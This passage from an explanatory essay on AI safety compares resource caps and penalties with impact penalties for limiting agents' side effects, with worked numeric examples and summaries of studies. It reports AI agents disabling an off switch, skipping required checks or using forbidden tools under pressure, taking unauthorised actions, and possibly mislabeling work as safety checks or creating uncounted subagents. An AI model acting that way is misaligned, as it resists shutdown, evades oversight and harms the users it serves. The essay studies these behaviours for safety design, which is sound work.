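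This extra work gives the designer a measure that avoids some of the proxy's failures. Attainable utility counts the 91 spare processors because they increase what the agent could do, and it counts the broken vase if one of the other goals requires an intact one. Relative reachability counts the vase but not the processors, because it ignores gains in ability.

Resource use is also part of what attainable utility measures. An agent that spends most of a fixed budget can no longer use that money for other goals. But if its computing time renews every day, the month-long calculation would barely affect its abilities once the calculation had finished.

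Neither measure reliably catches the message about the bank, because both track the agent's ability to act rather than the depositors'. Klassen and colleagues instead define side effects by how they affect other agents' ability to act. They use ordinary planning software to find plans that minimise these effects, by including the damage to others in the total that the software minimises.

Attainable utility also has the same subagent loophole as resource meters. Naiff and Goel describe earlier work showing that an agent can get round a limit on its own power by creating a subagent whose abilities the measure doesn't count. A measure that penalises only losses of ability doesn't have this particular loophole.

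### Selecting cheap plans or excluding expensive ones

A resource penalty and a hard cap rely on the proxy in different ways. On the company's server, a penalty on steps leads the agent to delete the folder, which loses 400 hours of work. A cap of 100 steps excludes only the move to a new system. If the capped agent picks at random among the four remaining plans, it loses about 104 hours of work on average, compared with about 483 for an agent with no limit that picks at random among all five.

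The order reverses if the agents can't delete the folder. The penalised agent then asks the files' owners and loses one hour, while the capped agent loses almost five hours on average.

A penalty therefore works better if the proxy holds among the plans that use the fewest resources, because the agent will choose one of those. A cap relies only on the weaker assumption that the worst plans take a lot of resources. The physical argument for the proxy comes closer to supporting this assumption, because building a factory takes many actions but deleting a folder does not. The message about the bank is a counterexample even to this weaker assumption.

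A cap doesn't steer the agent towards the careful plans below it, and a cap that is too low can rule them out. With a cap of ten steps, the only working plan left is to delete the folder. A designer who uses a cap to limit impact should therefore set it high enough to allow checking, even though this also allows some damage.

### What evidence would settle the question

Experimenters could test the proxy directly by giving agents tasks that can be done in many ways and measuring damage separately from resource use. They would then raise the penalty rate in steps. If the proxy holds, damage should keep falling as use falls. If damage starts to rise again, the agents have probably begun to save resources by skipping checks. The comparison should include only successful runs, because an agent that gives up at once uses little and changes little. The experimenters should also repeat the test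 with a series of caps, record what the agents acquire as well as what they use, and include stronger models, which may find damaging plans that use few resources and that weaker models miss.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein compared planners on three simulated problems: charging an electric car, driving round a racetrack and sailing. One planner saved computation by considering only the most likely outcome of each action, and another considered two outcomes. Their own planner considered every outcome in situations with an estimated chance of at least 25% of leading to a risky state, and only the most likely outcome elsewhere. Their planner substantially reduced side effects without affecting the running time.

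In these problems, it mattered where the planner used its computation, which a measure of total use cannot show. But the experiment covered only one kind of side effect, having to replan in an unsafe state, and the researchers told the planner which features made a state unsafe. An agent that had to find out where to be careful might need more computation.

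## Combining resource limits with impact penalties

A designer who doesn't trust resource use as a stand-in for impact can penalise impact directly and limit resources as well. The two measures can work against each other, because an agent often has to use more resources to do less damage.

### The baseline and the weight

Armstrong and Levinstein's AI, which maximises U = u − μR, trades its task utility u against its impact R. They measure R against a world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To make that world a real possibility, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI compares what it would predict if the signal arrived with what it would predict if the signal didn't. In one version, R is the largest difference this makes to the probability of any combination of the facts the AI tracks:

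R = max |P(facts | AI on) − P(facts | AI off)|

The weight μ is the minimum task utility the AI must gain to accept one more unit of impact. Choosing μ is hard because impact has no natural unit. In the version above, R can't exceed 1, so the penalty can't exceed μ. If the task is worth more than μ, even the most disruptive plan can score better than doing nothing.

Armstrong and Levinstein worry that lowering μ could take the AI straight past useful behaviour. Their more basic worry is that people may report and discuss anything the AI does, which could affect AI research or economic policy. If every useful action has a large and predictable impact, no value of μ is both safe and useful.

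### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, turn the attainable utility measure into a penalty. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward the agent could still collect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

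and the agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ·Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s)

Here R(s, a) is the task reward, Scale(s) is the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), and λ plays the same role as μ. The baseline is one idle step from the agent's current state, rather than a world without the agent.

Dividing by Scale gives λ a natural starting point. In Turner and colleagues' small grid tests, finishing the task ended the run and left the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal, so the penalty equalled Scale and the reward for finishing was 1 − λ. An agent with a λ above 1 therefore never finished. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ from there until the agent works effectively, which reduces the risk of deploying one that isn't cautious enough. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects in one of these tests. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli needed only one in larger worlds based on Conway's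 Game of Life (*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, 2020).

Turner has also proposed a budget of N units of impact, where one unit is the impact of making one paperclip. If the task is worth at most 1 and the designer divides the penalty by N, any action that exceeds the budget scores worse than doing nothing. The designer starts with a small N and raises it gradually until the agent is useful. But the designer can't know which plans a larger N will allow until they try it, and people who want more from the system will be tempted to keep raising it.

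### A careful plan and a quick one

Suppose an agent can finish a task in two ways, both worth 10. The careful plan uses 8 units of a resource and has an impact of 1. The quick plan uses 3 units and has an impact of 4. With a penalty rate of c per unit, the scores are:

- Careful plan: 10 − 8c − μ
- Quick plan: 10 − 3c − 4μ
- Doing nothing: 0

With μ = 1 and no resource limit, the careful plan scores 9 and the quick plan scores 6. The careful plan avoids 3 units of impact by using 5 more units of the resource, so it scores higher only when 3μ is greater than 5c. At μ = 1, a resource penalty c above 0.6 makes the agent switch to the quick plan, and a penalty above 2 makes it do nothing.

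A hard cap of 5 rules out the careful plan. The agent then takes the quick plan if μ is below 2.5 and does nothing if μ is higher. The quick plan produces what *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls "harmful success", its term for runs in which a coding agent completes a harmless request but causes unintended damage along the way. The finished task may reassure the user, who then doesn't look for the damage.

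Both limits can therefore discourage care. The designer can correct this by adjusting μ only if the limit is a resource penalty. Raising μ from 1 to 1.5 restores the careful plan under a penalty of 0.7, but no value of μ restores it under a cap of 5. Adjusting μ also fails under a penalty if c is above about 1.03, because any μ high enough to make the quick plan worse than the careful one also makes the careful one worse than doing nothing.

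The two penalties may also overlap, because attainable utility preservation already counts some resource use as impact. If it adds 0.1 of impact for each unit of resources used, the agent switches to the quick plan at a resource penalty of 0.5 instead of 0.6.

### Lowering μ under a resource limit

Starting with a high μ and lowering it seems cautious, but its safety depends on the resource limit in force at the time. This is what the agent in the example does as μ falls:

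| Resource limit | Does nothing | Careful plan | Quick plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | μ above 10 | μ between 0 and 10 | Never |
| Penalty of 0.5 | μ above 6 | μ between 0.83 and 6 | μ below 0.83 |
| Penalty of 1.1 | μ above 1.68 | Never | μ below 1.68 |
| Cap of 5 | μ above 2.5 | Never | μ below 2.5 |

Under the two tighter limits, the first useful plan the agent carries out is the damaging one. The same can happen when a designer finds a good μ with plenty of resources and then tightens the limit to save money. With μ at 2, for instance, the agent is careful without the cap but chooses the damaging plan under it.

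Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, point out that attainable utility preservation gives no principled way to choose λ for a given safety target. They adjust it during deployment instead:

new λ = λ + η·(harm − target)

The learned multiplier is updated using harm instead of cost, where harm is a number between 0 and 1 that someone records after each action. Scores from other models replace the auxiliary goals, and an action is penalised according to how far its scores differ from those of a safe default.

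In a text adventure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions and five smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 models scored them on such things as honesty and fairness. These are averages over ten runs of 100 steps:

| Target rate of violations | Actual rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

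The loosest target cut violations substantially with no apparent loss of reward, while the tightest reduced reward by more than a quarter. In a separate coding test, the rates also stayed fairly close to their targets.

Under a tight cap, this method would keep its guarantee, but the agent would usually do nothing. Suppose only the quick plan counts as harm and the target is 5%. With a resource penalty of 0.5, λ would settle near 0.83, and the agent would choose the careful plan in about 95% of runs. With a cap of 5 instead, λ would settle near 2.5, and the agent would meet the same target by doing nothing in about 95% of runs. Overman and Bayati also warn that controlling a long-run rate doesn't suit very rare disasters.

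### When care and the task share one budget

If an agent has only two plans, a cap either rules out care or doesn't affect it. An agent that can divide its budget more finely faces a trade-off under a cap too, because each unit it uses for care is unavailable for the task.

Take the running example again, with a chance of success of x/(1+x) from x units of work. Suppose the agent can also use y units to prevent side effects, which leaves an impact of 25/(1+y), and let μ be 1. At stakes of 100, a resource penalty of 1 and a cap of 13 both lead it to use nine units on the task and four on care. At higher stakes they come apart:

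| Stakes | Care under the penalty | Impact under the penalty | Care under the cap | Impact under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 400 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 8.3 |
| 2,500 | 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 18.3 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 25 |

Under the cap, each unit of resources spent on care is taken from the task, where it is worth more when the stakes are higher. The cap's shadow price therefore discourages care as a rising penalty would, whereas the resource penalty always lowers the score by 1 per unit. As a result, an agent under the cap is most likely to skip its checks on the jobs it considers most important.

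This assumes that the task work itself adds no impact. At stakes of 10,000, the penalised agent uses 99 units on the task, and if that work also adds impact, the capped agent may still do less damage overall.

### Side effects when resources run short

Agents cause side effects even when nobody limits their resources. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 15.2% of runs, the agent took an action that the user hadn't authorised, such as writing to an unintended recipient. The rate varied almost fivefold between models that completed similar shares of their tasks, so these actions aren't simply a consequence of getting work done.

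In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) measured how a tight token cap crowds out checking. They gave GPT-5.4 mini 1,000 questions about financial reports, with budgets from 250 to 42,000 tokens. One system answered in a single step, while the other planned, checked and repaired its answer. At 1,000 tokens, the single-step system got 18% right and the checking system almost none, because planning left no tokens for an answer. Checking started to help somewhere between 1,000 and 1,500 tokens. The study measured accuracy rather than damage, but checking for side effects also uses tokens.

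Agents may also decide to skip precautions. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes an agent with too few steps left for its required checks, so it must either fail its task or skip them. In the paper's experiments, high pressure lowered the share of rules that GPT-4o followed from 71% to 55%, while its success rate rose from 61% to 69%. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed fewer rules and also succeeded less often. These are older models, and the experiments mixed several kinds of pressure, including a case where the rules banned flying and no train could meet the user's deadline, so the results don't isolate the effect of a small budget.

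*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing a cap that rules out the careful plan. Each agent had a safe tool and a forbidden one for the same job, and the safe tool always returned an error. Messages then applied six kinds of pressure, including shortages of time, money and other resources. The paper examined four models most closely, and all six kinds of pressure made them more likely to use the forbidden tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the worst, scored 79% on the paper's measure of how often this happened. But the shortages existed only in the messages, and no agent could finish its task safely, so the results are probably a poor guide to budgets under which a careful plan uses more resources but is still possible.

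In both of these studies, the agent's best option was often to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found that agents lean strongly towards finishing their tasks. Across 12 models and 144 risky scenarios, adding an instruction about quitting made agents substantially safer. An operator could achieve the same with a tight cap, instead of relying on μ being high enough.

### When the impact measure is wrong

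An impact penalty can give an agent a reason to do something drastic. In the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, an earlier forum post by Armstrong, a critic imagines an AI that answers "yes" to a question about a computer program. The answer makes somebody sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. To bring the world back to its baseline, the AI breaks out and destroys Florida itself. The critic argued more generally that giving an AI a huge penalty to minimise seems likely to make it exert a great deal of power.

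Another commenter replied that the AI can always do nothing. If the task is worth at most 1 and doing nothing carries no penalty, the AI won't choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1. The designer then only needs a measure that gives every drastic plan a penalty of at least 1. The critic doubted that doing nothing would carry no penalty, since even the AI's circuits disturb the world slightly.

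A hard cap works regardless of who is right about the impact measure. Suppose the agent in the example has a third plan, also worth 10, that uses 100 units and does enormous damage that the measure misses entirely. At a μ of 1, this plan scores 10 and beats the careful plan. A cap of 10 units rules it out, and a resource penalty of only 0.02 per unit is enough to stop the agent from choosing it. But if the agent's objective values the third plan at 1,000, no resource penalty will make the agent choose the careful plan. It takes the damaging plan at any rate below 10 and does nothing at any rate above 10. Under the cap, it still chooses the careful plan.

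*Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) makes a similar comparison for learning systems that must also meet safety constraints. A hard limit in the surrounding software prevented budget violations under all the learning methods, while a penalty in the reward did not guarantee that the system would stay within budget. However, a hard limit prevents only damage that takes more resources than it allows. It would not stop an agent from starting a bank run with a short message, which takes almost no resources.

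### Whether raising the cap counts as impact

An impact penalty might also protect the cap. An agent constrained by a cap may have reason to loosen it, and the penalty discourages this if the impact measure counts loosening the cap as impact.

Whether an impact penalty counts raising a cap as impact depends on the measure. Turner and colleagues tested agents that would be shut down unless they disabled an off switch. The agent using relative reachability disabled the switch, because that measure penalises only losses of ability and staying switched on causes none. An agent using a version of attainable utility preservation that ignored gains also disabled it. The full version penalises gains as well, and the agent using it left the switch alone. By the same reasoning, a measure that ignores gains would not penalise raising a cap.

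A simple form of the full version also failed. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, discounted by a factor of 0.996 per step. Disabling the switch now is worth 250, and idling for a step first is worth 249. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore only 1, even though the agent's survival is at stake. The version that passed looked several steps ahead and compared acting with staying idle until after the shutdown.

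That works for a cap on time, but a cap on tokens is harder to handle. An idle agent uses no tokens and never reaches its cap, so it could always raise the cap later. Raising it now therefore appears to change very little, no matter how long a period the comparison covers. The designer would have to calculate the idle agent's prospects assuming the cap stays where it is. The penalty would then also apply when the agent asks the operator for more tokens, which the operator might prefer it to do.

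### Exempting safety work

If a resource limit discourages checks, an obvious remedy is to exempt them. Suppose the careful plan uses 5 of its 8 units for checks. With those exempt, both plans incur a penalty of 3c, and the agent prefers the careful one at any μ above zero.

When checks are exempt from the penalty, the agent gains by labeling ordinary work as checking, much as some models learned to disguise long reasoning as a direct answer. It also has no reason to stop checking. A ceiling on the exemption limits both problems. With 5 exempt units, false labels reduce the agent's penalty by at most 5c. Under a hard cap, the designer can reserve 3 units for work and 5 for checks, and an agent that mislabels everything still gets only 8. Separate caps would also stop important tasks from using up the resources needed for checks, provided work and checks can be metered separately.

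Lamb and colleagues gave agents a token budget that counted only their own reasoning and code, and told them that the task description and the environment's replies were exempt. An agent could therefore inspect a long file before changing it and use little more of its budget than the tokens needed to open it. This exemption has a clear boundary that software can enforce, because the source of each token is known. It is harder for software to distinguish reasoning about avoiding damage from reasoning about finishing the job.

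Impact penalties need exemptions too, or the agent can't do anything noticeable. Armstrong and Levinstein consider exempting the AI's message to its operators by comparing a world in which the AI sent the message with one in which a random generator produced the same message. This discourages the AI from influencing the world by other routes but leaves the message unrestricted, and they warn that this approach could still be very dangerous. In a narrower exemption they describe, an AI picks one of 1,000 stocks, and the designers exempt only the later announcement that its stock did best. The world after a successful pick must then resemble one in which a randomly picked stock happened to do best.

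An operator can avoid labels by running the checks outside the agent. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) examined 12 cases in which agents caused harmful side effects and attributed nine mainly to poor reasoning about consequences. Under pressure to complete a step, the agents took drastic actions without checking what those actions would affect or whether anyone could undo them. The paper recommends requiring both checks before an agent can use a high-impact tool. If the operator's software runs the checks, they use none of the agent's budget, and the agent can't divert that computation to its task.
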